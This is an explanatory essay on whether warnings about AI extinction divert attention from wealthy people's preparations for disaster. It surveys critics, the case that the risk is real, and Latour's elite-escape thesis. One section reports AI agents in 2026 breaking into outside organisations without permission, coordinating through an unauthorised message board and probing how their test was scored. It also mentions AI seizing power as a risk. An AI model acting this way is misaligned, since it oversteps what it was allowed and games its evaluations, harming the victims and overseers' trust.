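# Does public debate about AI safety distract from elite preparations for disaster?

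## What is the claim, and who makes it?

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including loss of human control over them. Fast Company Middle East explains that in most industries "safety" refers to things like side effects from medicines and deaths in car crashes, whereas people in AI safety have typically worried about machines so capable that humans could not stop them. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* describes the usual scenario, in which engineers keep building more intelligent systems until one surpasses the smartest humans, and great upheaval follows.

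Philosophers class the worst such outcomes as existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, according to Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an early attack on the idea. The term covers many dangers besides AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (reviewed in Hazel's *In Optimism Lies Urgency*, 2020), put the chance of such a catastrophe from all causes at one in six over the coming century.

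The AI part of this worry reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and dozens of others signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (CNN, *Forget about the AI apocalypse. The real dangers are already here*, 2023). By April 2026, campaigners at an event in Berkeley were teaching video-makers who normally cover romance novels or climate change how to warn their audiences about rogue AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10 per cent. The episode prompted many essays, including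 Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

Elite preparations are the steps that very rich or powerful people take to survive a disaster themselves, such as building shelters, buying remote land, getting second citizenships and stockpiling supplies. Futurism gives the popular list of AI billionaires' preparations: "property, passports, bunkers, firearms, and gold".

Some people suspect that public warnings about dangerous AI draw attention away from the preparations the rich and powerful are making for a disaster they expect.

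### Two older suspicions

Each half of this claim is older than the whole, and each can stand without the other.

The complaint that alarm about AI is a distraction grew out of work on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation, job loss and energy use. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, in *The New Artificial Intelligentsia* (2024), recalls how headlines about racist algorithms led her to give a talk called "Are Robots Racist?" in 2016. So when the extinction statement appeared in 2023, critics had years of cases to cite against it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told CNN that some companies may want to divert attention from the bias in their data and from how they train their systems. Myers West and Kak, in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, drew the same contrast between "x-risks", the insiders' abbreviation for existential risks, and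 the technology's uses today. These critics think the public is missing the ordinary conduct of AI companies, and their argument doesn't depend on elites preparing for disaster.

The suspicion that the rich are preparing for disaster dates back to fears of nuclear war. The Nation traces it to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the military and political elite plan to sit out the fallout in mine shafts and repopulate the world afterwards. The list of feared disasters grew after the Cold War, and it may or may not include AI. Salon (2025), which treats the whole subject as overblown, says the super-rich are planning for climate change, civil unrest, a deadly pandemic "or whatever else" might bring society down.

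Both suspicions applied to people like Altman. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that he prepared for survival and that his supplies included guns, gold and gas masks. In 2023 he signed the statement. It is natural to ask how his public warning of catastrophe is related to his private preparations for one.

### Deliberate diversion, latent function, side effect

People who say that AI-safety talk "distracts" from elite preparations may mean any of three things, and the differences decide what evidence would count.

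In one version of the claim, deliberate diversion, people promote talk of AI safety to turn attention away from something else. Someone who holds this view might say, "Technology executives warn us about killer machines so that nobody asks why they are buying land in New Zealand." This version requires people who intend to divert attention and are able to do it. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an essay from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, applies this reasoning to present harms. It describes an "attention-shifting strategy" and compares it with Elon Musk's promotion of the hyperloop in 2013, which the group says was meant to block a high-speed railway in California.

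In sociology, a latent function is a useful effect that nobody intended. In this version of the claim, nobody plans the diversion, but its usefulness to the powerful helps keep the talk going. A proponent might say, "No one designed it this way, but warnings about extinction attract money and airtime partly because they leave the rich free to arrange their own escape." Someone who holds this view can accept that everyone who sounds the alarm is sincere, but has to show how the talk's usefulness to the powerful affects how much of it there is.

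In the side-effect version of the claim, AI-safety talk takes attention from other matters, but this is not why the talk exists. Someone making this claim might say, "While the newspapers were full of AI extinction, hardly anyone was asking who gets a place in the shelters." This is crowding out, in which more attention to one issue reduces the attention, concern or money another receives. It would happen just as readily if the warnings were true and the people giving them had good motives.

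People often offer evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Suppose a researcher found that reporters who wrote about AI extinction wrote less about floods. That would be good evidence of a side effect, but a reader already suspicious of Silicon Valley would very likely take it as proof of deliberate diversion. A defender of AI safety can make the opposite mistake by showing that some prominent worrier is sincere, which weakens the claim of deliberate diversion, and then treating crowding out as refuted too. Even careful speakers blur the distinction. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified to the US Senate alongside Altman, told CNN in 2023 that the executives' motives "seemed to be mixed". He said some were probably sincerely worried, while others might be pointing to abstract possibilities to draw attention away from immediate ones. He was making a claim about intent,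 but only about some unnamed executives, and he offered it as a guess.

### Which disaster, and according to whom

Versions of the claim also differ on what is being hidden, though most often it is climate breakdown. Grounded AF's *The Super Rich Know We're Doomed*, a popular newsletter, calls two decades of climate promises "stalling tactics" by people who always knew that collapse was coming and are now heading for their shelters and yachts. It asserts that elites are preparing for disaster but undercuts the idea that they are keeping a secret. When readers say that Mark Zuckerberg must know something they don't, it replies that he knows only what climate scientists have been telling everybody for decades.

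CleanTechnica's *Douglas Rushkoff Says Tech Gurus Don’t Want You To Know What They Know* claims concealment in its headline. The article, from a clean-energy news site, retells the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's story of advising rich men on how to survive what they called "the event". It also shows how such stories get exaggerated when retold. It describes his hosts as five of the wealthiest tech billionaires on Earth, but his own account, *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, describes five very rich men from technology investing and hedge funds, at least two of them billionaires. They wanted to know whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from the climate crisis. The CleanTechnica article also quotes Rushkoff as saying that technology's leaders are afraid of their own AIs, so it is hard to read as a claim that fear of AI is a cover story and climate change the real concern.

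When people making this claim mention war, they usually present it as one possible disaster among others. In *The Intentional Collapse*, for example, Rushkoff explains "the event" as a nuclear disaster or climate catastrophe.

A third candidate is revolt against the rich. *Why AI Billionaires Are Building Bunkers (2026 Warning)* (2025) is a popular video whose description opens by offering a free guide to making content with AI. The video claims that AI will go from not good enough to good enough overnight, that jobs will vanish, and that AI company chiefs are cancelling public appearances and preparing for "the backlash". The description lists remarks, property reports and job forecasts as evidence, but none of them shows what the property owners fear.

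In other versions of the claim, the disaster is the disruption that AI itself brings. The fullest example is an essay on the technology site Silicon Canals, which contrasts Altman's speeches about safety with his reported plan to fly to Peter Thiel's estate in New Zealand. The essay argues that safety at the top of the industry works as a "class position", because those who decide how much risk humanity should bear are the least exposed to it. It argues that this shapes priorities, since extinction would kill the wealthy too and gets far more money and attention than job losses, which mainly threaten workers. This is close to a pure latent-function version of the claim, since it doesn't allege a plot. The essay also concedes that someone who sincerely fears a catastrophe could reasonably try to prevent it and prepare for it at once. Its boldest factual claim is that, among the wealthiest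 people, those working on AI safety and those buying boltholes are almost the same group, but it gives no count of the overlap.

A more extreme, fringe version holds that global elites will retreat to luxury bunkers, a catastrophe will kill 75 per cent of humanity, and AI will help the elite survivors rebuild society and rule the rest. Breaking Fiction's *From term papers to bunkers*, a sceptical newsletter, summarises this version from YouTube videos its author watched. In it, AI is a tool of the plan, and the warnings about AI hardly matter. The newsletter grants that parts of the story are true, since wealthy people do buy compounds and in a few cases bunkers, but says the mistake is to combine them into a single plot. RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), a commentary from an American policy institute, had predicted that AI would attract theories of this kind, partly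 because the technology comes from elites whom many people already distrust.

The political right has its own version of this suspicion. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom*, from another newsletter, The Dossier, treats both alarms as pretexts for government control. Readers who accept this wouldn't think the AI debate is hiding climate breakdown, because they see climate alarm as an earlier pretext.

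Named authors are more guarded. The journalist Jonathan Cook, in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, written during the alarm of September 2026, suggests that superintelligence may prove "a red herring" because billionaires are already wrecking societies and the planet without it. But he rejects the theory that the warnings are hype. He argues that AI firms tried to keep their recent troubles quiet, and that the news spooked investors more than it impressed them. He thinks the company chiefs spoke up to head off regulation and to keep their own researchers from quitting. His essay blames billionaires for catastrophe, but his argument doesn't depend on their hiding from it. A blog post from the same month, Collapse of Industrial Civilization's *The Escape Hatch* (2026), comes closer to linking the distraction to elite preparations. In an argument about technologists' fantasies of escape,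 it contrasts the "civilization-scale spectacle" of a company promising human-level AI with a city working out how to keep its elderly residents cool in a heat wave.

The clearest version by a named author is two sentences by Jem Bendell, a sustainability academic who became known for predicting that climate change would bring societal collapse. They appear in *After the Alarm*, a long essay of November 2025 mostly about how to use chatbots responsibly. Bendell remarks that bunkers are nothing new for billionaires, and that people should notice when bunkers come up in relation to AI "rather than other known drivers of societal collapse". The remark contains every part of the joined claim: the shelters, the AI talk and a different disaster out of view. But it is only a hint, and it fits the side-effect version as well as any other. Bendell doesn't accuse anyone of arranging the distraction,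 and elsewhere in the essay he calls the danger from superintelligent AI a real concern.

### How far scholars go

No established scholar appears to have published the full combined claim. Ruha Benjamin, who teaches at Princeton, comes nearest. In her 2025 Tanner Lectures at Harvard, she said that billionaires building bunkers against an AI apocalypse "are not reliable stewards of the collective good", according to The Harvard Gazette's *Future doesn’t have to be dystopian, says Ruha Benjamin* (2025). *‘We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures’*, from The Nerd Reich, a newsletter critical of the technology elite, quotes more of the first lecture. In it, she calls hype and doom "two sides of the same Bitcoin" and describes everyone else struggling on a "boiling planet". She discusses AI alarm, shelters and climate breakdown in one lecture, but connects them differently from the claim.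 She thinks the purpose of talk about dangerous AI is to persuade the public to entrust its fate to the people who build it. She does not say that this talk hides the bunkers, and the apocalypse she links to them is the AI one.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, also addresses both parts of the claim. She told The Irish Times, for *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that talk of extinction might be partly a marketing strategy for some people, and that many executives may overestimate how safe they are "with their fortunes and their bunkers". She objects that they are gambling with other people's lives, but she does not allege a cover-up.

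Other well-known authors make only half of the claim. Bender, Myers West and Kak argue that AI alarm distracts from present harms. So does Jack Stilgoe of University College London, whom Prospect quotes as saying that regulation built around "a future fantasy" loses sight of where power lies. Rushkoff and the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor argue that elites are preparing for disaster. The late Bruno Latour had a similar theory to the full claim, in which elites give up on a shared world and cover their retreat, but they do so by denying climate change. In *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, the economist Marty Hart-Landsberg finds a destructive political agenda beneath Silicon Valley's visions of AI, but the visions he describes are promises of plenty rather than warnings.

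### An odd way to hide a bunker

The combined claim has a problem that the distraction argument alone does not. Warning of catastrophe leads people to ask what the person giving the warning has done about it, as reporters did in September 2026, so someone who wanted to hide his preparations would do better to sound optimistic. NDTV's *Artificial Shows Sam Altman With Guns. What Are Tech Bros Hiding?* covered Coxon's warning together with the trailer for a film about Altman. Despite its headline, it reported that Altman had told *The New Yorker* about his preparations in 2016.

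If the disaster elites expect is AI, the claim of deliberate diversion fails, because warning the public about AI draws attention to the very thing they are supposed to be hiding. The Silicon Canals complaint about unequal exposure can still hold, since it doesn't depend on anything being hidden. Deliberate diversion is slightly more plausible if the expected disaster is a revolt against the rich, which is a different disaster from AI, but telling people that a handful of companies are gambling with their lives is unlikely to calm them.

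The claim makes most sense if public debate is about AI while shelter owners are preparing for a different disaster, such as climate breakdown or war. Its supporters can point out that a shelter is little use against a superintelligence bent on killing everyone, so anyone who builds one is presumably preparing for a more survivable disaster. In this version, people know about the bunkers but alarm about AI misleads them about what the bunkers are for, which is roughly what Bendell was hinting at. This still requires that the owners mainly expect something other than an AI disaster, and that the public would have understood what the shelters were for if nobody had mentioned AI.

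## Why do critics of AI safety call it a distraction?

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in the science journal Nature, made an influential version of the distraction argument a month after the extinction statement of May 2023. The editors thought talk of doomsday was crowding out discussion of present harms, including autocratic states' use of facial recognition. They argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also objected that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social effects of AI, told the journal that the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts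 as an expert".

The editorial likened talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors said that the idea draws attention away from present harms and that firms gain from this, but they didn't accuse anybody of misdirecting people on purpose, as a magician does.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, alleges that the distraction is deliberate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises her remarks from June 2023, in which she treats the story of AI as an existential threat as a diversion tactic used by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. She doubts the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then switch to warning of its dangers. The switch looks suspicious if they still hold the shares, but they could also have changed their minds.

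In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres added the historical argument that the people who warn about AI and the people who want to build it as fast as possible come from the same futurist movements. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls parts of their paper deceptive, but he concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have at least professed concern for safety while racing to develop AI.

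Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are more concerned with hype than with plots. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they name harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing. Their book *The AI Con* distinguishes AI's "boosters" from its "doomers". According to Eye magazine, they think the doomers merely add to the hype, because their warnings exaggerate the industry's importance while ignoring its present threats to people and the planet. On this account, even sincere warnings benefit the companies.

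Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, has called AI existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" (quoted by Häggström). She worries about surveillance and about how few companies control the computing power. At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Town Hall*, she explained how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could undermine privacy and security when built into operating systems. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) cites her in support of a stronger, latent-function claim that the existential-risk story "functions primarily as an ideological distraction" from the concentration of power. El Louadi quotes Whittaker as saying that public conversation "is diverted" towards science fiction, but the quotation does not identify who diverts it.

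### Doctorow's bubble

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights activist, updated the argument in June 2026 with *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. In automation theory, a centaur is a person helped by a machine, and Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a person who has to help the machine, such as a programmer checking impossible amounts of AI-written code. The publisher describes the billionaires behind AI as giving "a command performance for the bosses and investors" (reproduced in Progressive Geographies, *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, 2026).

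Doctorow explained the economics in an interview, Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026). A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors pay far more for a company that is still growing. Once a technology firm has saturated its market, its executives, who are paid largely in stock, need a new story about growth. He thinks the story that AI will replace workers can attract money even if it is false, because a salesman only has to convince employers, and early investors only have to sell before the collapse. He put the bubble at $700 billion when he wrote his book and $1.4 trillion by the time of the interview.

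In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), a post on his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow says that worrying about intelligent AI is "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He doesn't say whether the distraction is a side effect or deliberate. His economic account doesn't depend on either, because the investors he describes are buying a promise of cheaper labour, and they could have bought it even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Talk of extinction may help persuade them, since a machine that could end the world also sounds capable of doing an accountant's job, but someone would have to show that investors reason this way.

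Doctorow is also more sympathetic to people worried about AI than his slogan suggests. He calls some of them kindred spirits because they too fear technology in the hands of corporations that defy regulation. After sharing a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about it, Doctorow proposed that they first build open, publicly auditable technology to free people from today's corporations. He offered to help fight a dangerous superintelligence if one still loomed afterwards. If the same work can address both corporate power and superintelligence, the two concerns compete less than the word "distraction" implies.

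### The argument taken apart

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics made the distraction argument mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, so they wrote it out formally. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame debate around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI. The second premise is that if the talk has these four effects, it distracts from the real harms of today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so they test the premises by asking whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

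On hype and investment, they agree with the critics that funding rose. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and that the rush to develop AI then worried people. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. The critics do have one suggestive case. *Let's All Calm Down About AI's 'Extinction Risk'*, an opinion column in ITPro Today, recalls that DeepMind's founders spoke openly of the existential threat when they sought, and got, money from investors such as Peter Thiel more than a decade ago. The warning didn't frighten those investors away, but this doesn't show that it persuaded them to invest, since DeepMind was also offering them a chance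 at human-level AI.

The verdict on executives is more mixed. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent, but point out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement. They add that executives have long dominated policy in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. *Nature*'s editors had used nearly the same comparison for the opposite purpose, remarking that tobacco and oil executives don't tend to talk about how lethal their products might be. Both points can be true, since AI companies may get access to policymakers through money and also gain a reputation for understanding AI's dangers by warning of them. Kak complained about this, and a list of signatories is a weak answer because it doesn't show whom governments listened to. Swoboda and colleagues concede that executives who lobby for self-regulation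 could distract from present harms, but attribute this to the profit motive.

Swoboda and colleagues find only limited evidence that companies steer debate towards the future, and offer two counterexamples. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. And whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted everyone talking about danger. The OpenAI example is the better of the two, because Google was responding to a scandal it couldn't ignore, and its response is weak evidence of which subjects its executives raise when they have a choice. Swoboda and colleagues accept that a company could cause some distraction by talking only about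 abstract future systems while playing down current harms, but they think this would be risky, since frightened voters and politicians may demand more regulation now.

The critics' claim that AI safety distracts politicians from current problems is their weakest. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The 2023 British summit did emphasise existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think this is normal for an international meeting about global dangers. These examples are good evidence that lawmaking had not generally shifted towards future risks, at least up to 2024.

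Swoboda and colleagues also question the step from the four effects to distraction. They reply that attention isn't always a fixed quantity, and cite the blogger Erich Grunewald's figures, which suggest that interest in present harms didn't fall. Häggström notes that if the total attention given to the social effects of AI is fixed, more for safety means less for present harms. But alarm about safety might increase the total, and enough of the increase might go to present harms to leave them with more attention than before. Swoboda and colleagues grant that some distraction could still occur, for instance where one group wants to spend money on cleaning biased training data and another thinks this useless against a superintelligence. Overall, they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

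Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and published the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The paper lists his affiliation on its first page. The affiliation doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it is relevant where the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. Swoboda and colleagues several times count the lack of evidence for a causal link against the critics, though hardly anyone had looked for such evidence at the time. They also reconstruct a claim about effects, which they say they don't attribute to any individual, so their verdict doesn't address Gebru's accusation about motives.

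Some people who make the distraction argument have interests too. Swoboda and colleagues' examples include Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. Dismissing talk of extinction can help a company by sparing its most powerful models from special rules, even if such talk may also help a company by pointing regulators towards the future.

### If the danger is real

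The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answered the *Nature* editorial with a principle from risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An earlier version of the article, Price (2023), identifies him as a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which works in the field he was defending.

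The principle rests on expected loss, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide to the highest acceptable risk, and he puts its rate of serious accidents at about one in 10 million flights. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction would still mean an expected loss of 800 lives. He concludes that people need a much stronger case to set the danger aside than to look into it, just as an emergency department tolerates many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. He thinks *Nature*'s editors can't have had the expertise to be so sure.

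Price also accuses the editors of impugning scientists' motives, and here he is less fair. When he quotes the line about sleight of hand, he replaces "it draws" with "[to draw]", which turns a remark about an effect into one about a purpose. The journal did print an opposing letter in October 2023, Price and Connelly's *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (2023). Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on an economics blog with little sympathy for the worriers, also says the editorial dismissed the danger "without engagement".

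Price's principle is a good answer to anyone who says we should stop talking about extinction from AI. It is less help in deciding how much to talk about it, because nuclear war and pandemics could also be catastrophic. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay written in response to the extinction statement, asked whether extinction from AI was as urgent as an ongoing pandemic, a war that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, or climate change, which the statement hadn't mentioned. Price recommends studying short-term and long-term risks together, which is sensible but doesn't help a minister decide which risk to spend time on first.

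Doctorow also compares the worriers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and asks how anyone would know that they had lost such a bet. He says humanity has already spent $1.4 trillion looking for a god in the machine and could go on spending forever. But most of that money went on building AI, and people who urge caution aren't asking for another trillion dollars of data centres. They might well want fewer. The objection works better against precautions that have no stopping point. Price considers a similar worry, that tiny probabilities of vast disasters could be used to forbid almost anything, and replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, though this won't persuade a critic who rejects those estimates.

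Häggström, who says his heart is on the safety side, therefore thinks the quarrel turns on whether the risk is real. If Whittaker is right about the ghost story, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere. If she is wrong, telling people to be quiet about the danger is a serious mistake. He argues that machines far better than humans at the skills needed to seize power are possible, perhaps soon, and that without great care their goals may conflict with ours. He complains that critics who call this a distraction rarely explain where it goes wrong. (He then speculates about their psychology, which is close to what he dislikes in Gebru and Torres, though he labels it as speculation.)

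This is right about the word "useless" but not quite right about "distraction", which can mean either that one topic crowds out another or that attention is going to the wrong place. Suppose a hospital postpones hip operations because of a train crash. The hip patients do lose out, but nobody would say the crash had distracted the surgeons. Similarly, if the risk from AI is large, talking about it might take time away from discussing biased algorithms and still be worthwhile. That loss would have to be weighed against the benefit.

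A real danger can also be a distraction in the second sense. People can discuss it without reducing it, give it more than its share of attention, or use it as an excuse. A government might hold summits on extinction, pass no law that makes it less likely, and cite the summits when asked about facial recognition. *Nature*'s complaint about who gets to speak would still hold if the risk were proven large, since a real danger is a poor reason to leave the response to the companies creating it. The size of the risk determines whether AI safety deserves attention, but not whether a particular speech, summit or bill deserves the attention it gets.

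Some writers on both sides think much of the quarrel is avoidable. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a sceptical essay, says that catastrophes are more likely to come from flawed and rather stupid systems than from superintelligence. It accepts that discussing rogue superintelligence might be useful because it gets policymakers interested in AI safety, but warns that such an emotive subject could backfire.

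### The incidents of 2026

Many critics assume that the danger is purely speculative. In November 2025, for example, El Louadi drew up a table that sorted AI risks into observable and speculative ones. He listed a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, as speculative, and under "current impact" he wrote "None observed".

The following summer, AI companies disclosed that their own agents had entered outside computer systems without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and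 seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

None of this involved a superintelligence, and breaking into a company's computers is far from killing everyone, so El Louadi's entry is still literally correct. But the case for existential risk includes a modest claim and an extreme one. The modest claim is that AI systems will sometimes pursue a goal by means their makers never authorised, including outside the laboratory. The extreme claim is that future systems will do this so capably that humans can't stop them. The events of summer 2026 confirmed the modest claim. The extreme claim is still a forecast, and critics can argue that it is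 wrong, but they can no longer say that it has no basis in anything AI systems have done.

Critics can reasonably reply that careless companies were to blame. Somebody configured those tests badly, and Noema's sceptics had expected trouble from flawed systems. Doctorow could cite the break-ins as another thing corporations get away with. But even on this account, the incidents are present harms with real victims, and they are also evidence for what AI-safety researchers had been warning about. An article about the Hugging Face attack would cover both subjects, so it is hard to say which one it would distract readers from.

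### Power in plain sight

The critics write about what AI companies do to workers, citizens and markets. Even if they are right on every point, their arguments are not evidence about whether elites are building shelters. They don't complain of secrecy either. According to El Louadi, Whittaker says that the concentration of power is happening "in plain sight". On this view, wrongful arrests and biased lending are neglected even though anyone can read about them. In Doctorow's account, the closest thing to an elite escape is early investors selling their shares in time and leaving ordinary savers with the losses.

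Doctorow does discuss one disaster that might drive people into shelters, automated systems launching nuclear missiles by mistake, and his account counts against the idea that AI alarm hides it. In the Salon interview he says that people should have been worried about this for the past 45 years, but stopped "for no good reason" about 30 years ago. That was long before most people had heard of AI risk. He thinks fear of AI might even get them to worry about the missiles again.

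## How have scholars of technology explained elite escape and AI alarm?

Bruno Latour, a French philosopher known for studying how scientists establish facts, came closer than any other scholar to the combined claim. However, he was writing about climate change, and he died in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Down to Earth*, Latour (2018) began with three developments that he thought commentators had failed to connect: deregulation, growing inequality, and organised climate change denial. He suggested that all three make sense if a large part of the ruling classes had concluded that the earth no longer had room for them and everyone else.

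### Latour's lifeboats

In Latour's account, scientists, activists and others begin gathering evidence in the 1980s that the planet can't keep absorbing what people do to it. Some very rich people, alert to anything that might threaten their fortunes, believe the warning. They conclude that the damage will have severe consequences and that other people will have to bear them. They also decide to deny in public that the danger exists.

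Latour treats the three developments as parts of one retreat. Elites who expect no shared future have no reason to keep paying for other people's security, so they deregulate and dismantle the welfare state. Inequality soars because they want a "gilded fortress" for the few who will survive. And because they can't admit to any of this, they have to deny the threat they are fleeing. Latour compares them to people on the *Titanic* who know the ship is sinking, keep the lifeboats for themselves, and ask the orchestra to keep playing so they can escape before the other passengers notice the tilt.

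In this story, denial keeps the passengers from learning about the leak. If they knew, they would want seats in the lifeboats, or might make the crew repair the hull. Latour thinks the elites' real crime was to prevent that repair, because ordinary people could have pushed politicians to act in time if they had trusted the climate science early enough.

His one documented case is ExxonMobil, which published excellent research on the dangers of climate change and then, from the early 1990s, spent heavily both on extracting more oil and on a campaign to deny the danger. This is good evidence that a powerful company denied what it knew, but much weaker evidence that elites were preparing to escape. Exxon wanted to keep selling oil, which was reason enough to deny climate change even if nobody there believed the planet was lost or owned a shelter.

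Latour offers his hypothesis as a guess, says he has no authority in political science, and invites readers to disprove it and look for a better one. He fleshes it out with the "political fiction", a story in which he supposes what unnamed people thought and decided. He concedes that the story looks too much like a conspiracy theory. In its defence, he argues that people are quick to suspect when someone is hiding something from them, and that he can point to the plot's effects without seeing the plot itself, above all the public's loss of trust in facts. This defence is the weakest step in the book, because many of the voters he describes suspect that climate science is a hoax, and if public suspicion were evidence of concealment, theirs would count too.

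Latour was franker in interviews. In Latour and Riquier's *For a terrestrial politics*, from February 2018, he said that he used the word "plot" to make people think and had "absolutely no proof" that there was one. A year later, in Artnet News' *Bruno Latour, the Philosopher of Science Who Changed Art Theory*, he said the idea had been "more of a hunch" when he wrote about it, but that newer historical work had made him more confident. That work suggested to him that climate denial and the urge to deregulate had at least appeared at the same time. He didn't know whether denial was the hidden main cause or merely an accessory, and he offered his view as a claim "to be tested". The shared timing could mean that one was hiding the other, but it could also mean that the same companies disliked regulation in general, including environmental rules.

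In the book, the diversion is plainly deliberate, since the elites decide to conceal their flight. But Latour also describes denial as lying in cold blood and then forgetting the lie, which he thinks exhausts the liars and eventually drives them mad. His "obscurantist elites" end up half believing their own story. He also told the New Statesman in 2019 that anyone who read the science would think escape made a lot of sense, "if you're rich, that is". The magazine's profile connected his theory with the rich buying pasture in New Zealand.

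### What his critics objected to

The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni, in Dissent's *Material World*, said that Latour was flirting with "the paranoid style of climate politics". Her deeper complaint was that he didn't understand power well enough. Latour disliked it when people named capitalism or the rich as their enemy and told them to be more specific, but she thought these terms described well enough who shapes the world. She described capital as grabbing land when it needs to and abandoning it just as quickly. If she is right, places would be ruined and people stranded even if nobody had planned an escape. Latour's interviewer at Artnet News made a similar point, asking why he blamed a master plan rather than an irrational market. Latour replied that deregulation was a well-documented collective decision. That is true, but the documents don't show that people decided to flee, as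 his argument requires.

Stamenkovic (2019), in *The contradictions and dangers of Bruno Latour's conception of climate science*, is far more hostile. He accuses Latour of "unabashed conspiracism", complains that Latour never says precisely who the elites are, and objects that ordinary people may keep up their own denial without anyone deceiving them. The complaint about elites is right, and it is a serious problem for anyone testing the theory. If "elites" can mean oil executives in one sentence and the top one per cent in the next, one group's denial can always be matched with another group's preparations for escape. The objection about ordinary people is a little unfair, because in the same book Latour says that we are all "climate quietists" when we do nothing and hope that everything will be all right. But he attributes this to a general anxiety about losing the ground beneath us, and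 he never asks how much denial would remain if elites had funded none of it.

The historian James Delbourgo liked the book better. In *No More EasyJet* (2018), he judged it a success on the whole, but thought Latour couldn't account for the uglier passions and genuine hatreds in current politics. Some people who vote for a border wall are not reacting to a betrayal by the rich. Delbourgo didn't question the idea of elite escape, and remarked in passing that Richard Branson, Elon Musk and their friends were planning to leave for Mars.

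The publisher's blurb, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Bruno Latour, Down to Earth*, is less careful than Latour. It begins with a "could" but then states as fact that a conviction "shared by some powerful people" links the three developments. Readers who know only the blurb may well think that Latour had found such people.

### Five men in the desert

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff says he advised rich men on their shelters at a resort. His story is the most famous anecdote about elite preparations, but it rests entirely on his word. He has not named the men or the resort, and no other participant has come forward to confirm or dispute his account.

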